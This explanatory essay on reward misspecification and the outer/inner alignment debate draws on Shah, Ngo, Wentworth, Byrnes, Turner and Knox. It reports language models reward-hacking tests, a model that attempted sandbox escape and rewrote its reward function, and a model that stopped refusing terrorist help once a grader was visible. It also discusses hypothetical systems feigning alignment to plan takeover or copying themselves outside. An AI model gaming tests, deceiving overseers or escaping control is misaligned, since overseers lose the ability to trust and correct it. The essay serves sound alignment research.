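A bad solution to a good problem is not always goal misgeneralisation. In another of their examples, a system must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. A partner that knows the order is often present in training, and the system learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the system's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They call that a failure of capability. When they instead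 replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the system followed it skilfully and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards, and it did far worse than a system that moved at random.

More training sometimes turns a misaligned solution into an aligned one. Tree Gridworld rewards a system for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The system learns while it works, so there is no separate test. At first it rarely chops anything, and there are usually about ten trees. As it improves, it chops down nearly all of them, and its rewards stay near zero for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remain. But when Shah and colleagues stopped trees from growing back on empty land, the system drove the trees extinct, and further learning could not recover the rewards, even though the reward function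 was right throughout.

The remaining case is a bad problem with an acceptable solution, which depends on the optimiser being too weak to find the flaw. For example, suppose an automatic grader correctly scores ordinary written answers, whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns a grade of 2, although its true quality is −1. A simple way to optimise is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest grade.

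| Answers generated | Chance of picking a trick answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.26 |

The grader is equally misaligned in every row. It still does a good job with ten answers, and its owner may well be satisfied, but with a thousand it is worse than picking an answer at random.

Something like this happens with real graders. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), one model's scores represented true quality, and the researchers trained other models to imitate its preferences. As they used the imitations to choose among more answers, true quality sometimes rose to a peak and then fell. In other cases it fell from the start, so even weak optimisation isn't reliably safe. The rise and fall was easier to see when the imitating model had less training data, and the paper suggests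 that a small number of samples may then produce a deceptive gain. A softer selection rule, suitably adjusted, reached about the same peak and then stayed almost level.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) reports an argument by safety researchers that better optimisation without better specification will amplify the harm AI systems do. If so, acceptable behaviour from a weak optimiser is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave with the same reward function.

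### When the algorithm solves a different problem

A learning algorithm may also change the problem before solving it. Many algorithms clip rewards, replacing any reward above an upper limit or below a lower limit with that limit. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would suit games with very different scores.

Knox warns about clipping with an example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. Let staying parked be worth 0, and let p be the chance of a collision. As posed, driving is better than staying parked when

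$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}001}$$

After clipping to the range from −1 to 1, the reward for a collision is −1, and the condition becomes (1 − p) − p > 0. Driving is now better at any risk below one half. A stakeholder who accepts a risk of about one in a million might have approved the original reward function after careful thought, but the algorithm would still train the car to accept a risk of almost one half. Dividing every reward by a million would have kept the numbers within range without changing any ranking, but the reward for arriving would then be so small that an algorithm might struggle to learn from it.

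The algorithm's own discount factor can have a similar effect. According to Knox, it is never higher than the problem's discount factor, and it is usually at most 0.99 in the papers he has seen that use deep neural networks. A lower value moves what the algorithm optimises further from the task. Suppose a robot can fetch one parcel, which takes 50 steps, or a set of three, which takes 300, and the run ends after either. The problem gives one point per parcel, without discounting, so fetching three is better. With an internal discount factor of 0.99, the discounted value is about 0.61 for the single parcel and 0.15 for the set of three, so the algorithm trains the robot to fetch one. At 0.999, the values are about 0.95 and 2.22, and the robot learns to fetch three.

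Engineers can introduce the same kind of error when they cut training runs short to save time. Knox advises having the algorithm add its estimate of the return still to come, since the task hasn't really ended. Suppose a large maze has a reward of −1 per step and a goal 30 steps away, but each run stops after 20 steps. If the algorithm treats that limit as the end of the task, every policy returns −20, so training doesn't favor policies that head toward the goal.

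In all these cases the posed problem may be perfectly aligned, and the error lies in what happens to it afterwards. The engineer can easily check for such an error by comparing the trained policy's return, computed with the original rewards and discount factor, with that of a simple alternative, such as a car that stays parked. Researchers classify these errors differently. Hubinger, for example, came to use "inner alignment" broadly enough to cover the optimisation procedure.

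### Correct labels and a changed prompt

A language model's reward usually depends on its final answer, but training also affects the reasoning that leads to that answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheated.

They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a set of programming problems. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the faulty case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack.

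They first told the model to make sure its program passed the tests, even if this required special cases. It then hacked 28% of the time, according to another language model acting as judge. They generated ten answers for each problem, looked for honest ones, and threw out any remaining hacks. Azarbal also read many of the answers and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. That left 146 honest answers for training.

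The researchers trained one copy of the model on these answers together with the original instruction to pass the tests, and another on the same answers without that instruction. They then tested both on new problems of the same kind. The copy trained with the instruction hacked less than before, while the copy trained without it hacked significantly more, even though none of the programs it had learned from was a hack. It hacked nearly as much as a model trained only on hacks with the instruction left in.

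A reader pointed out that this last comparison is a bit misleading, because the model trained on hacks may have learned mainly to follow the instruction. The comparison between the two copies trained on honest answers doesn't have this weakness.

The reasoning before each program probably explains this. The model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as incorrect in 20%. In one passage, it considered adding a special case for the wrong test but decided to start with the correct logic, and then wrote an honest program. Such reasoning is a natural response to the instruction when it is present, but without it the model learns to think about gaming the tests unprompted.

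Results with other models support part of this. Training on the same answers with the instruction removed made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less after training. But in every model the rate ended up higher than when the instruction was kept. Nobody had yet tried the most direct check, which would be to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning.

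If the stakeholder cares only about honest programs, the labels in this experiment were right. They also pass Hubinger's test, because a model that performed optimally on them would never hack. The failure doesn't fit the usual picture of goal misgeneralisation either, because the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. Azarbal and colleagues saw the effect only in one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Azarbal has also described the reverse method, which generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains the model on them under a more tolerant prompt.

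In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that earned rewards for hacking in environments from its production training. The hacking led to misalignment elsewhere, and changing the training prompt altered how far the misalignment spread, even though the reward stayed the same. This method, known as inoculation prompting, explicitly justifies the unwanted behaviour in the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it may pass the tests by any means.

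*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misalignment scores rose clearly when a model began to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to. Models that hacked under a prompt presenting hacking as aligned behaviour scored very similarly to models that had never hacked. The researchers also tried to prevent misalignment without the prompt, by first training a model on invented documents in which hacking was compatible with being aligned. The model came to express this belief, even when they argued with it, but it still became misaligned.

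*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains inoculation as cutting the link between the flawed rewards and the situations the model meets in deployment. The model learns to hack when told it may, and most users won't tell it that.

It's unclear whether the changed prompt alters the problem or only the solution. The reward function still gives each program the same score. But the prompt is part of what the model observes, and a person who really said "pass the tests by any means" would rank a hack above an honest failure. The rewards are correct for that imaginary person but still wrong for the company, which wants working programs. On either reading, a list of rewards doesn't predict what the model will do outside training. A model that scores well under ordinary prompts may also still be misaligned, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment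 so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

Flawed rewards are common enough in practice to matter. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. More than 10% of them had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed hacking. In simulations, this model tried to escape from its sandbox, attack outside systems and rewrite its own reward function. Before this training, the same model did nothing comparable.

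Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) seems to describe the same model, and adds that the model behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

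## Objections to separating outer from inner alignment

Most researchers agree that the boat in CoastRunners had the wrong reward function and the coin collector in CoinRun had the right one. Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, argues that many other failures are harder to classify this way and that researchers shouldn't try. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to the plan behind the distinction because he thinks looking for an objective that is safe to maximise makes a hard problem harder.

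### A quiz with inconsistent answers

In late 2022, Shah gave a short quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. The quiz describes a system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers tell the system what they want and merge the pull requests they judge useful. The system earns a reward for each merge, and the programmers judge every pull request correctly during training.

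In the farm scenario, after deployment, the system builds farms where captive people spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The deception scenario has the same training and the same farms, but here the system noticed during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to win the programmers' trust while already planning to take over the world.

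A majority called the farm scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the deception scenario inner misalignment. Shah argues that these answers can't both be right, because the deception scenario is just the farm scenario with more information. Anyone sure that the deception scenario is inner misalignment should call the farm scenario either inner or ambiguous.

Shah suspects that people responded to the wording. Training seems to be at fault in the farm scenario because only the training process is described, while the system seems to be at fault in the deception scenario because its thoughts are described. But most failures of this kind involve both, since training produces a misaligned system that then works out how to do harm. Some researchers may also use "inner misalignment" to mean deliberate deception. Shah finds that usage unhelpful because he expects deception in the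 vast majority of catastrophes, whatever their origin.

A consistent researcher could have given both popular answers. If she thought only one in ten farm-building systems would have been plotting during training, "outer" might be her best guess for the farm scenario. One reader said he had reasoned roughly like this. Shah doubts many others did, because he expects most people to find plotting fairly likely once they hear about the farms. He also reports that people changed their answers quickly after some discussion. The quiz is therefore decent evidence that quick judgements are unreliable, but weaker evidence that researchers remain confused when they have time to think.

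### Rewards for situations that never arose

Shah argues that the verdict depends on what reward the programmers would have given in situations that never came up in training. There are at least two ways to describe the rule they were following. Suppose honest work leads to 20 useful merges a day, and the farms produce 100,000 useless ones.

| Reward rule | Honest work, per day | Farms, per day | Verdict on the farms |
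|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per merge | 20 | 100,000 | Outer misalignment |
| 1 point per merge that a free programmer would judge useful | 20 | 0 | Inner misalignment |

The programmers merged only useful pull requests, so the two rules gave identical rewards throughout training, and nothing in the training record shows which rule was the real one. CoinRun doesn't have this problem because its reward function is code, and anyone can check what reward it gives for a coin in a new place.

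Knox's ranking definition clearly settles whether a problem is aligned once the designer has chosen a reward rule. A rule that gives one point per merge ranks the farms above honest work, so that problem is misaligned. The other rule puts these two outcomes in the right order. The ranking doesn't depend on the system's thoughts, so the answer is the same in the farm and deception scenarios. But a team that has only a merge button and some conscientious programmers hasn't chosen a rule. One reader of the quiz concluded that the reward was ill-defined in both scenarios and that the failure was mostly in the specification. That seems right about the problem the team posed, but it doesn't explain why the system turned out as it did.

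Another reader pointed out that people can often find out what the reward would have been by running the code or asking the programmers. But the reader argued that a reward nobody gave can't have affected the trained system, so it makes no sense to classify the system's failures by it. Shah agreed that this was another good reason for scepticism.

The mathematics of a simple learning algorithm supports the point. In the most basic policy-gradient method, a system has adjustable numbers θ (theta) that determine its action probabilities. After a run with return G, the algorithm changes them by

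$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where α (alpha) sets the size of the change. The sum points in the direction that makes the actions from that run more likely. Only the states the system visited, the actions it took and the rewards it received appear in the formula. If a robot trains in a world without lava, a reward function that pays +100 for stepping in lava and one that pays −100 produce exactly the same robot, given the same random numbers.

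This argument does not cover systems that keep using the reward function after training. A chess program that searches ahead applies the rule for checkmate to positions that did not occur in training. A program that generates a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest grade relies on the grader's scores for new answers. A robot that keeps learning after deployment will receive the reward for lava the first time it steps in some. In such systems, a reward that played no part in training can still cause harm later.

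Shah considers another way of sorting failures, based only on the feedback the system actually received. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system behaved badly in new situations. This method points to a remedy, which is to correct the feedback for outer failures and vary the training situations for inner ones. Sorting by hypothetical rewards doesn't do that. For example, if a reward function is wrong only about lava and the robot never meets lava in training, correcting the function leaves the robot unchanged.

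The distinction still depends on what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding only good outputs, whatever the system's reasons, both of Shah's scenarios are inner failures, because the programmers never approved a bad pull request. If it means rewarding good outputs only when the system produced them for good reasons, the deception scenario is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded work the system did to fool them. The farm scenario is then ambiguous, because nobody knows the system's reasons.

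Another researcher traces the confusion to narrow tasks. Someone who wants help with code thinks it reasonable to leave kidnapping out of the reward function and still expect the system to avoid it, but someone designing a system to act on all human values could hardly leave it out. The researcher suggests deciding beforehand what the reward function should handle and what the rest of training should handle.

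Shah would keep the distinction only to organise a plan. A team would decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the system would do something bad. Even then he would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" and talk about the quality of the feedback, the range of training data, and what the system knows that its overseers don't.

### Behaviour, cause, cognition and continued training

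Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) describes several ways to distinguish the two. The first, based on behaviour, applies to a policy that earns high rewards in training and is then placed in a new environment without further training. If the policy acts competently but undesirably there, the failure is outer misalignment when the original reward function gives this behaviour a high reward, and inner misalignment when it gives a low one. If the policy is merely incompetent, its capabilities have failed to carry over, and the failure is neither outer nor inner misalignment.

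By this standard, the farms are an outer failure if forced merges count toward the reward and an inner failure if they don't, which is the ambiguity Shah later found. Ngo anticipates this ambiguity, writing that when the new environment is very different from the old one, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, even for human judges. He also sets aside cases where a system tampers with the process that produces its rewards, because neither label fits them well. Forcing people to press the merge button could arguably count as tampering.

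Ngo's next approach is to classify a failure by its main cause. The failure is outer if the main cause is incorrect training rewards, and inner if it is inductive biases, which are a learning method's tendencies to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. He suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the bad behaviour. If correcting a few would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer.

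Every training reward in the quiz was correct given what the system did, so both scenarios look like inner failures. But researchers have proposed rewards that also depend on activations, the internal signals of a neural network. If such a reward could have detected and penalised the plot, the deception scenario would be an outer failure by Ngo's test. He accepts that the boundary between outer and inner failures moves as methods improve, and even welcomes this, because outer failures are easier to see and so easier to fix.

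The cause of a failure is also hard to measure when rewards and biases both contribute to everything a policy does. Suppose that either correcting 5% of the rewards or slightly changing the network would have prevented a failure. Shah objects that such a failure has no single root cause.

Ngo prefers to look at what the system is trying to achieve. He defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of those outcomes' value. A final goal keeps this correlation when the other features are held fixed, while an instrumental goal mostly loses it. For example, merges are an instrumental goal for a system that values them only because they lead to more computing power. A system is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences, and the misalignment is outer to the extent that different training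 rewards could have prevented it.

In the deception scenario, the system was already misaligned while it was writing useful code. Ngo argues that a policy with almost any final goal could earn as much training reward as an aligned one by pretending to be aligned, so changing the rewards might not have helped, and it is natural to call the failure inner misalignment. The farm scenario doesn't specify the system's goals. The system may have been plotting, or it may have learned to like merges and discovered the farms only later.

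Finally, Ngo considers systems that keep learning after deployment. If penalties would quickly change such a system's goals, he attributes a catastrophe largely to poor rewards during deployment and calls it an online outer failure. If the goals would persist through many penalties, he attributes the catastrophe to earlier training. He also considers how fast the system can do serious damage, a point he takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, because good feedback helps little if the system can disable its overseers in a few steps.

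Applied to the quiz, the four approaches give these results:

| Sorting by | Farm scenario | Deception scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Outer if forced merges count as reward, otherwise inner | The same |
| Cause | Probably inner, as every training reward was correct | Probably inner, unless a reward could have detected the plot |
| Cognition | Unclear, as the system's goals are unknown | Misaligned from training onwards, and probably inner |
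| Continued training | Outer if penalties could have stopped the farms in time | Probably not outer, as a plotter may learn only to avoid being caught |

Ngo advises researchers to switch between these approaches depending on their purpose. That is sensible for research, but it means that "this was an outer alignment failure" conveys very little unless the speaker says which approach they are using.

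### Whether the training distribution belongs to the problem

An earlier dispute had shown how far apart two careful definitions could be. In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), John Wentworth treated the training environment as part of the objective. For him, outer alignment meant that every system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment. His argument starts from the policy that does best in training:

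$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[G]$$

Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in deployment. If that policy is optimal in training, outer alignment has failed, because the best policy for the training objective is a bad one. If it isn't optimal, the training algorithm has failed to find the best policy. So if outer alignment holds, only imperfect optimisation can cause bad behaviour in deployment.

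Wentworth illustrated this with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success in an ancient environment. A taste for contraceptive pills didn't reduce reproductive success before the pills existed, so perfect optimisation in that environment wouldn't have removed it. He therefore counted it as an outer failure. His model for a true inner failure was a gene that biases inheritance in its own favour. Such a gene exploits a weakness in the search itself, so it spreads even though it harms the organism.

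In the discussion that followed, Ngo objected that no training environment matches the real world exactly, so nearly every failure in deployment would count as an outer alignment failure. Wentworth replied that the environments needn't match, as long as the training method can handle the differences that matter. Hubinger objected that his own definition concerned only the objective function, judged with unlimited data, including data from deployment. A deceptive model must misbehave on some input, so it can't be optimal on an outer-aligned objective. Hubinger therefore always counted deception as an inner alignment failure. Under Wentworth's definition, the objective was wrong if a deceptive model is optimal in training.

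Wentworth wasn't satisfied, because unlimited data still has to contain some mixture of cases. His example was a program that looks for cancer in medical scans. The same image can come from a patient with cancer or from one without, so the best answer depends on how often each happens. To put numbers on it, suppose that 70% of patients with a certain image have cancer at the training hospital but only 20% at the hospital that will use the program. If a share w of the combined data comes from the training hospital, the proportion with cancer is

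$$0.7w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.5w$$

A program that maximises the number of correct answers should output "cancer" when the probability of cancer exceeds one half, which happens when w is above 0.6. More data doesn't change that threshold. For reinforcement learning, Hubinger's appeal to the environment the system will actually encounter does determine the mixture.

The two men disagreed less than it first seemed. Wentworth added an update accepting that the others were using "outer alignment" to exclude errors of generalisation. In those terms, his result is that outer alignment, full optimisation and no generalisation error together guarantee an aligned system. He still thought learned optimisers were a separate problem only when they exploited flaws in the training algorithm.

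Knox's definition is closer to Hubinger's on this point, because how often an outcome occurs in training doesn't affect whether the two rankings match. A reader in the same discussion showed why this is attractive. If only the training distribution counted, a reward function that gave +100 for lava would count as outer aligned when the training world had no lava, and a robot that later walked through lava to collect the reward would count as inner aligned. Under the ranking definition, that reward function is misaligned for anyone who would rather the robot stayed out of lava, even if training contains none.

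The training environment can still be wrong, for example if a simulator has faulty physics. It helps to name that fault separately because an engineer corrects it by changing the simulator rather than the rewards.

### A defence for rewards based on behaviour

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, defends the distinction for a large class of reward functions. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as almost every reward function in the literature does. He has argued that a system trained with such a reward can end up with the wrong motivation in two ways. He calls it an outer failure if the system was rewarded for doing the wrong thing or penalised for doing the right thing, and an inner failure if it did the right thing for the wrong reasons and was rewarded.

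Byrnes's definition answers the quiz consistently. It classes both scenarios as inner failures, because nobody can point to a moment in training when the system was rewarded for behaviour the programmers didn't want. The definition also doesn't require guessing what a programmer on the farms would have wanted.

Systems that plan show most clearly why good behaviour can have bad motives. In the kind Byrnes has in mind, a learned value function estimates how good each plan is, and the reward function only corrects the estimate afterwards. The two functions tend to agree on familiar plans but may disagree on new ones. The value function could give a high score to a plan to copy the system onto an outside computer, and any penalty would arrive only after the copy had escaped. So even a perfect reward function wouldn't guarantee a safe system.

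Shah replied that Byrnes's definition was one way of classifying failures by training feedback, where feedback is "good" if it rewards right actions and not wrong ones. He agreed that the definition was meaningful but doubted it would help much with real failures. If programmers wrongly approve 3 pull requests in 10,000 and the system later builds farms, it isn't clear whether those three approvals are enough to make this an outer alignment failure.

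The distinction also becomes less useful once rewards depend on a system's thoughts, because a designer can then penalise bad reasons directly. Byrnes thinks designers should be working on such rewards. He expects rewards based only on behaviour to lead eventually to systems that scheme, because the learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. His defence of the distinction therefore shows that the two labels describe different events in today's usual kind of training, but not that people can solve the two problems separately or that solving both is the best route to safety.

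### Turner's case against the plan

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues against each step of a plan to write an objective that captures what people want, train a system on it, and make the system care only about that objective.

Turner's first premise is that such an objective has to withstand a very capable opponent. Suppose the aim is to make diamonds, and the objective is the number of diamonds an expert thinks a plan would produce. A system that cares only about this objective wants high estimates rather than diamonds, so it has a reason to look for a plan that fools the expert. Turner compares this to building a superintelligence that cares only about toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. He is 95% confident that any objective of this sort can be fooled,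 because there are so many possible plans and the judgements involved are so imprecise.

Turner adds that nobody has written a safe objective for any real-world task of this kind. Researchers have failed even with modest goals, such as making a copy of one strawberry and then doing nothing else. He infers from these failures that the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

His second premise is that a training objective doesn't have to describe the goal. As in the policy-gradient formula, a reward changes a system by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded action. Turner compares the loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, because the treats build habits that help it learn to stand. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their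 own sake, and the training would have failed if the dog ended up wanting treats for lifted paws above all else.

The third premise is that a system doesn't need to adopt the training objective as its only goal. Turner's evidence comes from people, whose brains have circuits that produce rewards. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to maximise the output of those circuits. When people do pursue reward directly, the results can be terrible. Turner cites a woman who had an electrode implanted for chronic pain and found that stimulating herself with it gave her intense pleasure. Over two years she neglected her family and hygiene, sometimes pressing the button for whole days. In his terms, human kindness and loyalty are inner alignment failures, and a plan that rules out such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

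Turner also argues that outer alignment, taken literally, is impossible. Any device that produces rewards is a physical object, and a system with enough freedom of action could increase its reward by altering the device. Adding a penalty for tampering doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the system needs ten steps to break into the device and loses 1,000 points on each, but can then make the device give it a million points a step. It would recover the 10,000 points in penalties on the next step.

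### Replies to Turner

The impossibility argument depends on what "reward function" means. Turner distinguishes between the physical device and the mathematical function the device is supposed to compute, and the ranking definition concerns the function. If a robot breaks its parcel counter so that it shows a million, a function that gives one point per delivered parcel still gives the robot nothing for doing so. A designer who uses the counter's reading as the reward has written a different function, which ranks a broken counter above a day of real deliveries. Turner's argument is a good reason to distrust that second function, but it is no reason to think that no function can rank outcomes correctly.

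In comments on a draft of Turner's essay, Christiano said that the reward needn't match human preferences exactly. It only has to track them well enough, over the states the system can reach, that the system can't predict where the two will differ. Another researcher similarly defines outer alignment relative to a particular system's abilities. By that standard, a grader with a rare flaw might be good enough for a program that generates ten answers but not for one that generates a thousand. Turner responds that the objective must then correctly judge every plan the system is clever enough to consider, and must keep doing so as the system improves. This is still a demanding requirement, though less so than safety against every possible optimiser.

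Hubinger privately offered Turner a looser version of outer alignment, in which the designer wants a system with the goal that the reward function describes. Turner tested this with a maze that has a gold coin at the end. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a button when the system reaches the coin. A system could fool the observer by putting a convincing video screen behind the glass, but this wouldn't matter if training had produced a system that simply wanted gold coins. Turner expected Hubinger to respond that the flaw is harmless in principle, but that in practice the designer would need more rewards to rule out a preference for silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception. Hubinger agreed that this was a reasonable description of his view. Turner had little objection to this version, and mainly objects to the demand for an objective that stays safe however hard a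 system maximises it.

In a reply that bears on the chisel metaphor, Byrnes agrees that a reward function doesn't literally want anything, and he endorses the title of Turner's essay. But he thinks some changes to a reward function would generally make things worse. One example is replacing a function that rewards a system exactly when it does what the designer wants with one that sometimes rewards something else, where both depend only on visible behaviour. The new function would also reward the motives that produce the unwanted behaviour.

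Turner concedes most of this. Other things being equal, he says, it's better to reward a system for good actions and penalise it for bad ones. He accepts that it's sensible to reward a chess program for winning, since the board is fully visible and the rules determine exactly who has won. But he rejects the further claim that the reward signal must be sensible in situations far outside human experience.

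The dog is only a partial exception to Byrnes's rule. The trainer rewards lifted paws for a while and then stops, after which only standing up earns a treat. If the treats for lifted paws continued, the dog might never learn to stand, just as a permanent bonus for calibration kept the astronomers from making their observation. A designer who knows the task can also give this kind of help through potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Turner's example shows that temporary rewards can be useful without being aligned, but the trainer still must know what she ultimately wants the dog to do.

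Another of Turner's examples is harder for a defender of accurate rewards to answer. A system that cares about people has orders not to leave its laboratory without permission. Testers convince it that somebody outside is dying and that there's no time to ask, so it leaves, and they penalise it. The penalty may be exactly what the stated rule requires, yet it could weaken the system's concern for people as well as its willingness to break out. The 2025 experiment in which a language model learned to cheat from honest answers also supports the view that correct rewards don't determine what a system learns.

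Turner suggests that these points make alignment easier. One reviewer agreed that rewards only shape a system indirectly, but concluded that designers therefore have even less control over what they get. Turner regards predicting how rewards turn into values as the main unsolved problem, and doubts that anyone will have a precise theory in time. His essay offers no finished alternative. He makes a strong case that his opponents' approach is very hard, but to show that it's harder than necessary, he would also need to show that another approach is easier.

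The evidence from human beings doesn't settle this. Turner estimates that it provides about one bit of evidence against the standard plan, which doubles the odds against it. Someone who had given the plan a 50% chance of being a good approach would now give it one chance in three. Byrnes reads similar evidence as a warning. Many people refuse an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would reward, and some take medication to block its effect. That is good for them, but if an AI system altered its own reward function in this way, its programmer would find it hard to predict what it would do next. Human values did diverge from the brain's rewards, but in a direction nobody chose.

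### Claims about the problem that survive

Neither objection changes how a reward function ranks outcomes. The self-driving car's original reward function ranks a 10% risk of crashing above staying parked, whether the car's software aims for reward, has some other goal or has no goals. A stakeholder can therefore compare that ranking with her own before training starts. Shah's quiz does add the condition that somebody must have defined the reward for the outcomes being compared. A formula usually meets this condition, but a reward that depends on a programmer pressing a merge button may not.

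People often take too little care when they attribute a failure to a reward function's misranking. Suppose a car's reward function rewards speed on icy roads far too highly, and the car crashes on ice. If the car trained only on dry roads and its software doesn't consult the reward function when it drives, the error about ice can't have caused the crash. The reward function was still misaligned, but something else caused the crash. To blame the reward function, an investigator would have to show that the error affected rewards the car received in training, or that something used the function after training.

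Turner's argument also implies that a good system does not strictly require an aligned problem. Imperfect rewards sometimes produce good habits, and a designer who understood training well enough might use such rewards on purpose. The ranking definition does not require the system to care about its rewards, so a designer can accept the definition without adopting the plan Turner criticises.

A developer can use a reward function only to shape a model and discard it after training, but she would still need a correct ranking to choose between the models that different training runs produce. If her ranking is faulty, she may keep the wrong model.

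## Checking a written reward function against preferences

A designer can look for errors in a reward function's ranking before training a system with it. She describes two things that might happen, adds up the rewards for each, and checks that the better one has the higher return. Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows of for finding misalignment.

### A crash and a parked car

Comparisons are easiest when everybody agrees on the answer, because the designer then doesn't have to interview anyone. In Knox's example, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another never leaves its parking space. Suppose the reward is +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. If the first car completes four stretches before it crashes, the returns are

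$$G_{\text{crash}} = 1+1+1+1-1 = 3, \qquad G_{\text{parked}} = 0$$

The reward function ranks the crash above staying parked, so it is misaligned for anyone who would rather the car stayed parked. This mismatch doesn't measure the size of the error, but the error is probably serious when people strongly prefer one outcome to the other, as they do here.

Raising the penalty to 5 corrects the ranking for this drive but not for one that crashes after six stretches, because the points for progress grow with distance while the penalty stays the same. The designer could instead reward the share of the route completed, so that the total for progress never exceeds 1. With any crash penalty above 1, every drive that ends in a crash would then score lower than staying parked.

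In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found a different mismatch with this measure of progress. A car that always stops halfway earns the same for progress as one that completes half its trips and doesn't start the others, because both average half a route per trip. For their own commutes, Knox and colleagues would prefer the car that cancels half its trips.

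### Indifference points

A reward function that ranks a certain crash below staying parked may still accept too much risk. To find out how much, the designer calculates the break-even crash risk, which Knox and colleagues call the indifference point. If q is the chance of a crash, then

$$(1-q)\,G_{\text{arrive}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

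With the earlier returns of 10, 0 and −50, q is 10/60, or one crash in six drives. If a drive is 10 km long, that is roughly one crash per 60 km. Knox and colleagues count a drive that ends in a crash as half a drive, which lowers the figure to 55 km.

Distances are useful here because statistics on human drivers come in the same form. For a drive of length L, the distance per crash at the indifference point is

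$$D = L\left(\frac{1-q}{q} + \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −c, then driving 10 km and staying parked have equal expected reward when the car averages D = c + 5 km between crashes, assuming crashes happen halfway through the drive on average. Each extra point of crash penalty raises D by one kilometre.

The test works for any task with a safe option and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which the player can finish the level now or chase more points and risk running out of time.

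A stakeholder may find it hard to name an acceptable risk. For some outcomes, Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit of reward. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million, a figure meant for weighing small changes in the risk of death. By that figure, a trip worth \$20 to a passenger would justify a risk of death of at most one in 580,000.

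### An audit of driving research

Knox and colleagues applied both tests to published research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They reviewed all 13 papers they could find on the subject from leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus six from respected venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run, so the researchers wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details.

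One of the ten tasks seemed to allow no collisions, which left nine reward functions to test. For each, Knox and colleagues estimated the return of a drive that crashes halfway, a parked car and a successful drive. They left out discounting, assumed the car drove well apart from the crash, and used a 1 km route when they had too little information to estimate its length.

| Task and year of paper | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
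|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Town driving, with human examples, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway driving, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, from camera images, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving, CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
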